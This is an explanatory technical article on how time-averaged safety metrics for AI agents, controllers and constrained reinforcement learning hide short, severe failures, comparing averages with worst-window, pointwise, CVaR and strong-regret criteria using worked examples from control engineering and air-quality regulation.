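# How time-averaged safety metrics hide short, severe failures in AI agents

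## Averages, worst windows and pointwise limits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model or another learned policy works through a task step by step, calling tools, running code or moving a robot. Developers and regulators often judge an agent's safety by an average, such as violations per step, incidents per thousand runs or crashes per million miles. Averages are easy to compute and compare, but they spread a short, severe failure over all the time in which nothing went wrong. A long enough record can therefore contain a disaster and still have a low average.

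A run is one execution of an agent on a task from start to finish. In a hypothetical run of 10,000 steps, a violation signal records at each step how badly the agent is breaking a safety limit, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as badly as the scale allows). The signal is 0 for 9,988 steps and 0.9 for 12 consecutive steps somewhere in the middle, perhaps because the agent is copying customer records to a public server. The signal adds up to 12 × 0.9 = 10.8, so its time average is 10.8/10,000 = 0.00108. The worst stretch of 20 steps includes all 12 bad ones and averages 10.8/20 = 0.54, and the maximum at any step is 0.9.

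A second run might have a signal of 0.00108 at every step, perhaps because the agent always keeps slightly more detail in its logs than the policy allows.

| | 12-step burst | Constant signal |
|---|---|---|
| Time average | 0.00108 | 0.00108 |
| Worst 20-step window | 0.54 | 0.00108 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.00108 |
| Exposure (share of steps in violation) | 0.12% | 100% |

The two runs have the same time average. The harmless-looking run is more than 800 times worse on exposure, which ignores severity. Only the worst window and the maximum reveal the burst, which is a transient violation, meaning one that is short compared with the run and severe while it lasts.

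### The three criteria

Write $T$ for the horizon (the length of the run in steps) and $v_t \geq 0$ for the violation signal at step $t$. The time average is

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t .$$

The worst window of length $w$ is the highest average in any $w$ consecutive steps:

$$W_w = \max_{1 \le s \le T-w+1} \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=s}^{s+w-1} v_t .$$

A pointwise limit with tolerance $c$ requires $v_t \le c$ at every step, or equivalently that the maximum, $P = \max_t v_t$, is at most $c$. Both of the runs above fail when $c = 0$, but only the run with the burst fails when $c = 0.1$.

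The window length connects all three, since $w = T$ gives back the time average and $w = 1$ gives the maximum. Whenever $w$ divides $T$,

$$A \le W_w \le P .$$

The first inequality holds because we can cut the run into $T/w$ blocks of length $w$, and the time average is the mean of the block averages. At least one block therefore has an average no lower than $A$, and that block is one of the windows. The second inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

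When $w$ does not divide $T$, the first inequality can fail. The signal (1, 0, 1) has a time average of 2/3, but both of its two-step windows average 1/2. The discrepancy is small in long runs because $\lceil T/w \rceil$ overlapping windows are enough to cover the run, so $A$ is at most $\lceil T/w \rceil\, w/T$ times $W_w$. That factor is 4/3 for the example above and 1.002 for windows of 30 steps in a run of 10,000.

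Computer scientists have arrived at worst-window criteria more than once. In real-time systems, where a program must finish each job before a deadline, *SAW* (2020) uses "weakly-hard" limits, which allow at most $m$ missed deadlines in any $K$ consecutive jobs. If the signal is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is a worst-window limit of $m/K$. It falls between a hard limit, which is pointwise, and a soft one, which tolerates any miss. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses a worst-window measure called PeakRisk, the highest rate of violations in any 1,000 consecutive steps, for a simulated car that has to adapt to changing traffic.

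Averaging over a window much longer than the violation dilutes it, just as averaging over a long run does. In the opening example, a 1,000-step window gives 0.0108, only ten times the time average, while a 12-step window gives the full 0.9. This is a concern for PeakRisk because Tomashevskiy describes the violations as sparse and burst-like.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of methods for training agents under safety constraints, distinguishes limits on a summed or averaged cost from limits that must hold at each time step. *FISAR* (2020) shows that a limit on each step is equivalent to a limit on the total if the cost is 1 for any breach and 0 otherwise, and the budget is zero. When the budget is above zero, this equivalence no longer holds, and a long run can keep its average cost within budget despite several breaches in a row.

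### An allowance that grows with the horizon

Suppose a developer accepts any run whose time average is at most $a$. The signal may then add up to $aT$ over the run. A violation of height $M$ that lasts $k$ steps uses up $kM$ of that total, so the run passes as long as

$$k \le \frac{aT}{M} .$$

With $a = 0.01$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $M = 1$, the limit allows 100 steps at full severity, and they can all be consecutive. If the run is a million steps long, the same limit allows 10,000.

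In a short run, with $T$ below $M/a$ (here 100 steps), a single violation at full severity exceeds the whole allowance and fails the run. A 1% average limit therefore works as a pointwise limit on severe violations in short tasks, and most benchmark tasks are short. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 steps on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, 33 on TerminalBench (command-line work) and 10 on BixBench (science), with the longest runs reaching 200. The 12-step burst would raise the time average of a 28-step run to 0.39, far above the limit of 0.01.

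Deployed agents can run for far longer. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions with a simulated user, one of the longest sessions took the agent over 1,000 steps. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, describes processes that run for hours or days and may call the model thousands of times, and *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) deals with tasks that last days or weeks. The 10,000-step run is longer than these benchmark runs but plausible for a deployed agent. A developer who sets a 1% limit using 28-step tasks and then applies it to such an agent has made the limit much less strict, probably without noticing.

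A worst-window limit avoids this problem. If no $w$-step window may average more than $b$, then a violation of height $M$ can fill at most $bw/M$ steps of any window, regardless of $T$. With $b = 0.01$ and $w = 100$, that allows one full-severity step in any 100 consecutive steps. The total over 10,000 steps can still reach 100, as before, but the violations must be spread across the run.

Researchers who verify software by modelling it as an endless game encountered the extreme case, where $T$ is infinite. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) points out that a limit on the long-run average permits bad stretches of unbounded length. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013) prevents this by requiring the system to make up any local shortfall within a set number of steps. A system that meets this window condition also meets the average one, but the reverse does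 not hold.

*Benzene*, a workplace safety regulation in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), limits a worker's exposure to an average of 1 part per million (ppm) over eight hours. Eight hours contain 32 quarter-hours, so under that limit alone a worker could breathe 32 ppm for fifteen minutes if the air were clean for the rest of the shift. The regulation prevents this with a second limit of 5 ppm over any 15 minutes.

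For some other substances, *Air contaminants*, a standard from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, sets a ceiling that exposure "shall at no time exceed". Where instantaneous monitoring is not feasible, it applies the ceiling to a 15-minute average instead. A pointwise limit is only as fine-grained as the measurements used to check it. Similarly, if an agent's log has one entry per tool call, a script that deletes ten thousand files is recorded as one step.

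Regulators do not always choose the shortest available window. Sulfur dioxide can harm people with asthma within 5 to 10 minutes when they breathe it during exercise. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Sulfur Dioxide* (2010) replaced the 24-hour and annual averages with a 1-hour limit. Health and environmental groups wanted a 5-minute limit. EPA refused because 5-minute readings vary so much between years and places that areas would repeatedly move in and out of compliance, disrupting their control programmes. It also expected the 1-hour limit to hold down most of the short peaks. The groups replied that EPA gave stability too much weight and that nothing in the record linked stability to protecting health. Even the 1-hour limit is not a strict worst-window limit, because it applies to the 99th percentile of daily peaks, averaged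 over three years. In most places, the three worst days of a year therefore do not count.

### Steps, runs and deployment time

A published safety figure has usually been averaged more than once. Suppose the 12-step burst occurs in one of every 100 runs on a single day, and the agent works without fault in the other 99 and on the other 89 days of the quarter.

- Averaging over the steps of the bad run turns 0.9 into 0.00108.
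- Averaging over that day's runs turns 0.00108 into 0.0000108. This is a fleet average, an average over many runs or copies of an agent.
- Averaging over the 90 days, with equal traffic on each, leaves 0.00000012.

For the customers whose records went to the public server, severity was 0.9 throughout.

A better criterion at one layer loses its benefit if the results are averaged at the next. If the developer computes the worst 20-step window for each run on the bad day and then takes the mean over all 100 runs, the 0.54 becomes 0.0054. A metric's definition therefore needs to specify the operation used at every layer, which is one reason to report violations both per step and per run.

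An earlier decision on sulfur dioxide shows how a national average can hide local harm. In 1996 the EPA found that short bursts could impair the breathing of tens or hundreds of thousands of asthmatics a year. It still declined to add a short-term limit because the likelihood of exposure was "very low when viewed from a national perspective". The American Lung Association and the Environmental Defense Fund sued, and in 1998 a federal appeals court sent the decision back because the agency had not explained why infrequent, local events could not be a public health problem.

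### The chance of at least one violation

Under a pointwise limit, the relevant measure is the share of runs with any violation. Suppose each step has an independent 0.0001 chance of a violation. A run of 10,000 steps has no violations with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so about 63% of runs have at least one, even though the expected average is only one violation per 10,000 steps.

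Ord (2025) applied this arithmetic to task failures in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If an agent's risk of failure is constant over time, it has a half-life, which is the task length it can manage with 50% success. The length it can manage with 80% success is about a third of that. By the same calculation, half of all runs in the safety example would stay clean for about 6,900 steps, and 99% would stay clean for about 100 steps.

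A pointwise limit can fail many safe runs even when the detector is rarely wrong. If the detector wrongly flags one clean step in 10,000 and its errors are independent, 63% of perfectly safe 10,000-step runs would fail.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, and violations often come in clusters. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives the correction for long records. If the expected number of violating steps is $\tau$, the chance that a run has no violations is $e^{-\theta\tau}$, where $1/\theta$ is the mean cluster size. With $\tau = 1$ and clusters of ten, $\theta = 0.1$ and the share of runs with a violation falls from 63% to about 9.5%. The average violation rate is unchanged, but an affected run now contains about ten violating steps rather than one or two.

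Failures can also cluster by task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by the evaluator METR. In 83% of the sets of runs, the agent either always succeeded at the task or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. These are failures to finish a task rather than safety violations, but the same pattern would matter for safety. Suppose one task in 100 carries a 0.01 risk of a violation per step and the rest carry none. The pooled risk is still 0.0001 per step, but only 1% of runs contain a violation, and each of those contains about 100 violating steps.

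So a single average is compatible with 63%, 9.5% or 1% of runs going wrong, and more data of the same kind may not show which is correct. Ord has since replaced the constant hazard with one that declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish that decline, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish the two explanations, under further assumptions about how the early part of a long task compares with a short task.

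Measurements on robots show that the chance of a violation rises with task length. In one task collection from *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on long ones. Exposure per triggered safety check fell over the same range because longer tasks trigger more checks, which increases the denominator.

In deployment, the number of queries plays the part of the horizon. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one bad output over $n$ queries as

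$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that query $i$ produces one. Evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest $p_i$, which a small test set will probably miss and an average over queries will bury. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate the largest values instead. Working from 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse.

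### When an average is the right measure

A time average is the right measure when harm adds up and someone can repair it. Total damage is then proportional to the sum of the signal, which is $T$ times the average, so it doesn't matter whether the bad steps are clustered or spread out. For example, if an agent wastes computing budget, a hundred wasted calls cost the same in one burst as over a month, and the owner can make up the loss. Occupational medicine makes a similar distinction. Maier (2005) explains that full-shift averages mostly guard against the effects of long-term exposure, such as chronic organ damage, while *Occupational Exposure Limits*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), reserves ceilings and 15-minute limits for substances that act quickly.

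The average is the wrong measure when harm has a threshold or can't be undone. If damage begins only once the signal passes 0.5, the burst at the start of this section does damage for 12 steps and the constant run never does any. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a database. Without a backup, no number of clean steps afterwards brings the data back, so those steps should not be counted in the denominator.

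In many cases in between, people can reverse the harm if they get to it in time. For these, the window should probably be no longer than the time they have. If a leaked password becomes dangerous after twenty steps, a limit on the worst thousand steps is of little use.

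## Stable controllers with large transients

Control engineers had to choose between measuring averages and measuring peaks long before AI agents existed. A controller, such as a thermostat or a car's cruise control, compares a measured quantity with its target and acts to reduce the difference, called the error. To test a controller, engineers often change the target suddenly and record the error $e(t)$ until it settles.

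### Integral and peak criteria

An integral criterion adds up the error over the whole test. Integrated absolute error is $\int |e|\,dt$. Integrated squared error, $\int e^2\,dt$, is easier to handle mathematically and gives large errors more weight. A third criterion, $\int t\,|e|\,dt$, weights each absolute error by the time since the start. Peak criteria instead record the largest value, such as the overshoot, the farthest the controlled quantity goes past its target. In *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, Sarhadi (2025) recommends using both kinds because he considers the error integrals essential but not sufficient. He divides the integrals by the length of the test to get time averages.

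A small error integral does not limit the peak error, because a narrow spike has little area. An error of 1,000 that lasts a thousandth of a second adds 1 to the integrated absolute error, the same as an error of 1 that lasts a second. Squaring the error raises the spike's contribution to 1,000, but a narrower spike could still be arbitrarily high without adding more. The time-weighted absolute error is the least sensitive of the three to early spikes. If the same spike occurs a tenth of a second into the test, it adds only 0.1.

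The area does limit the peak if the error's rate of change is limited. If the error can't change by more than $L$ per second, a spike of height $M$ takes at least $M/L$ seconds to rise from zero and at least as long to fall back, so its area is at least $M^2/L$. Heavy machinery has such a limit, but software agents mostly don't, since a single tool call can take the violation signal from zero to its maximum.

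Tuning a controller to respond faster can also make the peak worse. Sarhadi describes systems that first move the wrong way when they receive a command, as an aircraft can when it changes altitude. No controller can remove this undershoot, and a faster response may deepen it.

### A heater that passes and fails

Suppose a small component must stay less than 10 degrees above its normal temperature. Let $x_1$ be the number of degrees above normal and $x_2$ the opening of a heating valve, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The component loses heat while the valve closes by itself:

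$$x_1' = -x_1 + 100x_2, \qquad x_2' = -2x_2 .$$

The eigenvalues of this system, which give the rates at which its two basic patterns of motion grow or decay, are −1 and −2. Both are negative, so the system is stable: any disturbance eventually dies out. If the component starts at its normal temperature with the valve fully open, then $x_2 = e^{-2t}$ and

$$x_1 = 100\,(e^{-t} - e^{-2t}) .$$

The temperature peaks at $100(0.5 - 0.25) = 25$ degrees when $e^{-t} = 1/2$, which is at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ seconds. It is above the limit from 0.12 to 2.18 seconds, about 2 seconds in all.

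The area under the whole curve is 50 degree-seconds, so the average error over 10,000 seconds is 0.005 degrees, or 1/2,000 of the limit. The root-mean-square error is still only 0.29 degrees.

For shorter windows, the worst one starts and ends at the same temperature, since otherwise sliding it towards the hotter end would raise its average. Solving for that position gives the highest average in any window of $w$ seconds:

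$$W_w = \frac{50}{w}\tanh\!\left(\frac{w}{2}\right).$$

| Window | Highest average (degrees) | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | 0.005 | Pass |
| 10 seconds | 5.0 | Pass |
| 5 seconds | 9.9 | Pass |
| 4 seconds | 12.1 | Fail |
| 2 seconds | 19.0 | Fail |
| Single instant | 25 | Fail |

The temperature curve is the same in every row, but the verdict changes at a window length of about 4.9 seconds. The right window depends on the component. A 5-second window is too long if one second above the limit cracks the component. But if damage depends on the heat absorbed over ten seconds, this transient is harmless and a pointwise limit would be needlessly strict.

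These are averages of the temperature itself, so cool moments offset hot ones. The violation signal would instead be the excess over 10 degrees, or zero below that, so time spent under the limit would not offset a violation. Its worst 2-second average is about 9, but its average over the full 10,000 seconds is only 0.0018, so a long average dilutes the violation even without the offset.

### Why a stable system can grow first

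Eigenvalues describe where a system ends up, and they can say little about what happens on the way. The heater has two eigenvectors, which are directions in which its state shrinks without turning. One is $(1, 0)$, which shrinks as $e^{-t}$, and the other is $(100, -1)$, which shrinks as $e^{-2t}$. They are only about 0.6 degrees of angle apart. The starting state is a small difference between two long vectors that point almost the same way:

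$$(0, 1) = 100\,(1, 0) - (100, -1) .$$

The second vector shrinks twice as fast as the first, so they stop cancelling and a large $x_1$ appears before both die away.

A normal matrix has eigenvectors at right angles, so this cancellation can't happen, and a stable system with such a matrix moves towards zero from the start. Trefethen and Embree's 2005 book *Spectra and Pseudospectra* covers non-normal matrices. The 2026 review *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* uses the term "non-normal amplification" for temporary growth in a system whose eigenvalues are all negative.

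One way to detect the problem is to change the matrix slightly and see how far the eigenvalues move. In the heater's matrix, the entry for the effect of temperature on the valve is zero. Changing it to 0.02 brings an eigenvalue up to zero, and anything larger makes the system unstable. The pseudospectrum is the set of all eigenvalues that changes of a given size can produce. *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2017) explains that if changes of size $\epsilon$ can move an eigenvalue a distance $\eta$ into the unstable region, some starting state grows by a factor of at least $\eta/\epsilon$. The largest such ratio is the Kreiss constant. For the heater it is about 17, and the actual growth is a factor of 25.

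Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, design feedback that makes this constant as small as possible, partly because a large transient in a nonlinear system can trigger effects that the linear equations leave out. The system may then become unstable or start to oscillate, so a brief transient can determine the system's long-term behavior. In machine learning, *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) uses a step-by-step version of the Kreiss bound to study temporary growth during training.

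### Enforcing a limit at every moment

Model predictive control (MPC) enforces limits on a system's states, called state constraints, by planning ahead. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the next $N$ states and chooses the inputs that minimize an objective function while keeping every predicted state within its limits. It applies only the first input, then plans again from the new measurement. Engineers can also write such limits in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on signals over time.

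A control barrier function checks the present moment instead. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive exactly where the system is safe, such as $h = 10 - x_1$ for the heater. The controller may then use only inputs that satisfy

$$h' \ge -k\,h$$

for some chosen $k > 0$. The safety margin can shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, defines safety as never leaving a given set of states, and argues that control theory has paid it much less attention than stability.

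Adding a cooler that removes up to $c$ degrees per second shows how much cooling is needed to stay within the heater's limit. With $k = 1$, the barrier condition requires 90 degrees per second of cooling at the start, and the temperature never rises above about 7, which is more cautious than the limit requires. With $k = 10$, the temperature comes close to 10, and a controller that cools as little as the condition allows needs at most 45 degrees per second.

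If a cooler with capacity $c$ runs at full power from the start, the peak is $(100 - c)^2/400$. With a capacity of 30, the peak is therefore at least 12.25 degrees, and with a capacity below about 37, the limit is impossible to meet. A capacity of 40 is enough, but only if cooling starts early. The minimal-cooling controller with $k = 10$ would delay cooling too long and then need more than 40.

Prediction helps with this last problem. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) builds its barrier from the smallest safety margin predicted over a horizon, so good moments in the forecast cannot offset a bad one. Disturbances are still a problem. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) guarantees only that a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set.

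A fault, a disturbance or an inaccurate model can also leave MPC with no plan that meets every limit. *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, by Afonso and Galvão, reviews what engineers do in that case. It separates physical limits, such as a valve's maximum opening, from operating limits that the plant's operator has chosen and may relax.

One approach finds the shortest time for which the controller must ignore the operating limits. This restores compliance as early as possible, but the violation before then can be large. The alternative softens the limits by adding a penalty for violations, often the sum of their squares, to the objective the controller minimizes. Afonso and Galvão compared the two on a simulated vehicle that started at position 1.5 when the limit was 0.5. Its acceleration limit was so low that no controller could have brought it back within the position limit in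 under 15 steps. The shortest-time method met all the limits sooner than the penalty method.

Softening replaces a limit that applies at every moment with a penalty on violations added up over time, and the size of the penalty determines how strictly the limit is enforced. Afonso and Galvão found that smaller penalties gave behaviour closer to having no limit. Soft limits are still normal practice, which Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues (2013), in *Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation*, attribute to the conservatism of methods with full guarantees. *Output Constraint Softening for SISO Model Predictive Control* adds that hard limits on outputs can cause stability problems, and that engineers usually choose the degree of softening by trial and error.

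### Why designers wanted averages

Some physical systems average out errors. When a process feeds a mixing tank, for example, a batch that is slightly too strong blends with one that is slightly too weak. For this case, Caltech's *Other Time Domain Specifications* recommends the plain integral of the error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. That integral would also be zero for a system that oscillates forever, so it can be badly misleading elsewhere.

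Averages also became important because the most profitable way to run a plant is not always to keep it steady. Economic MPC directly minimises the plant's running cost, while ordinary MPC steers the plant toward a chosen target. In *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings simulated a chemical reactor that makes a useful product and a waste product. The controller kept switching the heat supply between its lowest and highest settings, and earlier work had shown that cycling such a reactor can outperform its best steady state. Cycling is acceptable if the operator can store the product and deliver it later.

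Bayer, Müller and Allgöwer explain in *Average Constraints in Robust Economic Model Predictive Control* that if a plant settles, its long-run average equals its value at the target, so the designer can check the average in advance. If the plant keeps moving, the controller has to enforce a limit on the average during operation, for example to keep the average feed flow within what the storage can hold.

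Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings (2012) introduced average constraints for this purpose in *On Average Performance and Stability of Economic Model Predictive Control*. The controller tracks a balance, adding a fixed allowance at each step and subtracting what the plant actually used. The plant's total predicted use over the next $N$ steps must fit within that balance. This calculation resembles the cost budgets of constrained Markov decision processes in reinforcement learning.

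Unused allowance carries over without limit, so here too it grows with the length of the run, and the plant can use it up in one burst. Only the pointwise limits, which the algorithm also enforces, restrict how severe that burst can be. Angeli and colleagues recognized that a long-run average guarantees little. One of their examples is a signal that equals 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 at all others. Its average tends to zero even though it keeps returning to 1.

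Mueller, Angeli and Allgoewer (2014), in *Transient average constraints in economic model predictive control*, replaced the endless average with one over a fixed period, motivated by limits on how much material or heat may enter a reactor in a given time. In the notation of Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer (2019), in *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints*, the constraint is

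$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=k}^{k+T-1} h(x(j), u(j)) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } k \ge 0 ,$$

where $T$ is now the length of the window, $u$ is the input, and $h$ is positive when the plant is over its limit. This is a worst-window limit built into the controller, which has to remember the last $T - 1$ values of $h$, because what it may do next depends on what it has just done.

Here $h$ can be negative, so time under the limit offsets time over it within the same window. Rosenfelder and colleagues compared windows of 3 and 6 steps in a small simulation where the lowest-cost states were over the limit. The system stayed in those states longer with the 6-step window. An operator who pays the plant's running costs therefore has a reason to ask for a long window, whether or not the equipment can tolerate longer periods over the limit.

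Korda and colleagues limit the average violation but also put a hard cap on the violation at each moment. Their main example is indoor comfort, for which building standards set a yearly allowance in kelvin-hours (degrees outside the comfort range multiplied by hours). An allowance of 100 would permit 1 degree too warm for 100 hours or 20 degrees too warm for 5 hours, and the cap can rule out the second. Their controller tightens its limits when it has used much of the allowance and loosens them when it has used little. It can also give older violations less weight, so that they gradually drop out of the average.

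## Cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning

Model predictive control needs a model of the plant, but a reinforcement learning agent starts without one and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, for choosing each action based on what the agent observes.

The simplest way to make such an agent safer is to subtract a penalty from its reward for each violation. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object that the designer has to guess the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They recommend a separate limit on safety costs instead.

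The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a task in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds the violation signal $v_t$, which researchers in this field call a cost, and a budget $d$ for the total cost of a run, $C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t$. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

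$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d .$$

Dividing the constraint by $T$ gives a limit of $d/T$ on the average cost per step, where the average is taken over time and over all the runs the policy could produce. Clean steps can therefore offset bad steps in the same run, and clean runs can offset bad runs.

Many versions also multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This especially hides late failures. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same violation at the start.

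### Safety Gym and its budget of 25

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for testing agents under such constraints. A robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so the total counts unsafe steps regardless of their severity. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, every run lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, so a robot that stays within budget has unsafe interactions on at most 2.5% of steps on average.

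They also report a cost rate for the whole of training, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. The matching target is 25/1,000 = 0.025. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 runs, so the target allows 250,000 violating steps. A robot could spend every step of its first 250 runs in violation and still meet the target if it had no violations afterwards.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer training run could "average away" bad behaviour early on, and that training with wild swings in cost can have the same cost rate as steady training. They still prefer the cost rate because a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. This is reasonable if every violation does about the same harm, which is the assumption behind the 0-or-1 cost.

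Their results show how much a budget can reduce reward. On average across the 18 environments with hazards, adding an adaptive penalty to PPO, a standard training algorithm, cut the excess over the budget to 2.6% of its original level but also cut the reward to 24%. Constrained policy optimization, which calculates a new penalty at every update, kept 78% of PPO's reward but also 59% of its excess.

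### One disastrous run in a hundred

Suppose a policy has no violations in 99 runs out of 100 but violates the safety constraint at all 1,000 steps of the other run. Its expected cost is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, well within the budget of 25. The policy would still pass if one run in 40 failed like this.

It could not pass if disasters were any more frequent. Because $C$ is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

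$$P(C \ge x) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{x} \le \frac{d}{x},$$

so a budget of 25 ensures that at most 2.5% of runs are in violation throughout. For knocked-over vases that may be acceptable, but for injuries it is not.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. If $q_u$ is the total cost that only a fraction $u$ of runs exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u \, du .$$

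For the policy above, $q_u$ is 1,000 when $u$ is below 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The mean is therefore 1,000 over the worst 1% of runs, 200 over the worst 5%, and 100 over the worst 10%. The policy exceeds a CVaR limit of 25 for every $\alpha$ below 40%.

CVaR is hard to estimate because the tail contains few runs. A test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of including no disaster, in which case the estimated CVaR is zero. With 200 runs that chance falls to 13%, but the estimate for the worst 1% still depends on two runs.

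CVaR also doesn't correct for averaging within a run. If one policy violates its limit for 25 consecutive steps in every run and another does so on every 40th step, both have a total cost of exactly 25 and the same CVaR for every $\alpha$. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the expected maximum number of consecutive steps with a cost, which is 25 for the first policy and 1 for the second. But this measure is averaged over runs, so the policy with one disastrous run in 100 scores only 10, the same as a policy that always has ten bad steps in a row. Taking the CVaR, across runs, of the cost in each run's worst window would address both kinds of averaging.

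### Error cancellation during training

Most training algorithms for constrained problems use a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty automatically. At round $k$, the algorithm improves the policy $\pi_k$ on reward minus $\lambda_k$ times cost, then updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d)\big),$$

where $J_k$ is the policy's expected total cost and $\eta$ is a step size. When the policy is over budget, the weight rises and the agent becomes more cautious. Once it is under budget, the weight falls and the violations can return, so the cost may swing around the budget instead of settling.

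Suppose the budget is 25 and the expected cost alternates between 40 and 10 from one policy to the next. The differences from the budget, +15 and −15, cancel. Every second policy is 60% over budget, yet the cost rate over all of training is exactly the target of 0.025.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain that this error cancellation also affects the mathematical guarantees for such algorithms. The usual guarantees limit the growth of the plain sum over $K$ rounds, called weak regret. Strong regret counts only the positive part of each term:

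$$R_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d), \qquad R_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; J_k - d).$$

In the alternating example, weak regret is zero after every second round, while strong regret reaches 7,500 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to $K$. Weak regret returns to zero because overly cautious rounds cancel out unsafe ones, even though driving too carefully in one run doesn't undo the damage from a crash in the run before.

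To damp the swings, Müller and colleagues add a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied and a term that pulls the weight $\lambda$ towards zero. They prove that strong regret then grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$, so the share of policies over budget by any fixed amount shrinks towards zero. It may shrink extremely slowly, because the bound on that share falls only as $K^{-0.07}$, and halving the bound takes roughly 20,000 times as many rounds. The standard method's bound on weak regret is much tighter, at about $K^{0.5}$.

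In simulations, the method did better than the bound suggests, using settings chosen by trial and error rather than from the theory. On random problems with five states and five actions, the standard algorithm kept breaking the constraint, while the damped version stabilized. A larger learning rate made the standard algorithm oscillate faster but did not reduce the size of the swings. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had already bounded the positive part for a different algorithm, which starts by running a policy that satisfies the constraints by a margin.

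Strong regret still averages over runs, because each $J_k$ is an expected cost. The policy with one disastrous run in 100 has $J_k = 10$, so it adds nothing to strong regret. Counting only the positive part stops a cautious policy from offsetting an unsafe one, but a policy's clean runs still offset its disastrous ones.

No algorithm can be safe in every round without some prior knowledge. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent in an unknown environment can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried that action at least once.

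### Stricter constraints

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways to write a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The table below applies the main ones, along with CVaR and a limit on the chance of a high total cost, to two policies that each have an expected cost of 10. One policy has a disastrous run once in every 100 runs, and the other has ten violating steps at random points in every run. The limits are illustrative.

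| Constraint | Formula | One disastrous run in 100 | Ten scattered violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | 10, pass | 10, pass |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[v_t] \le 0.025$ for every $t$ | 0.01, pass | 0.01, pass |
| Chance of a high total | $P(C > 25) \le 0.05$ | 0.01, pass | 0, pass |
| Chance of any violation | $P(v_t > 0 \text{ for some } t) \le 0.05$ | 0.01, pass | 1, fail |
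| Tail risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(C) \le 25$ | 200, fail | 10, pass |
| Almost-sure total | $P(C \le 25) = 1$ | 0.99, fail | 1, pass |
| State-wise | $P(v_t = 0 \text{ for every } t) = 1$ | 0.99, fail | 0, fail |

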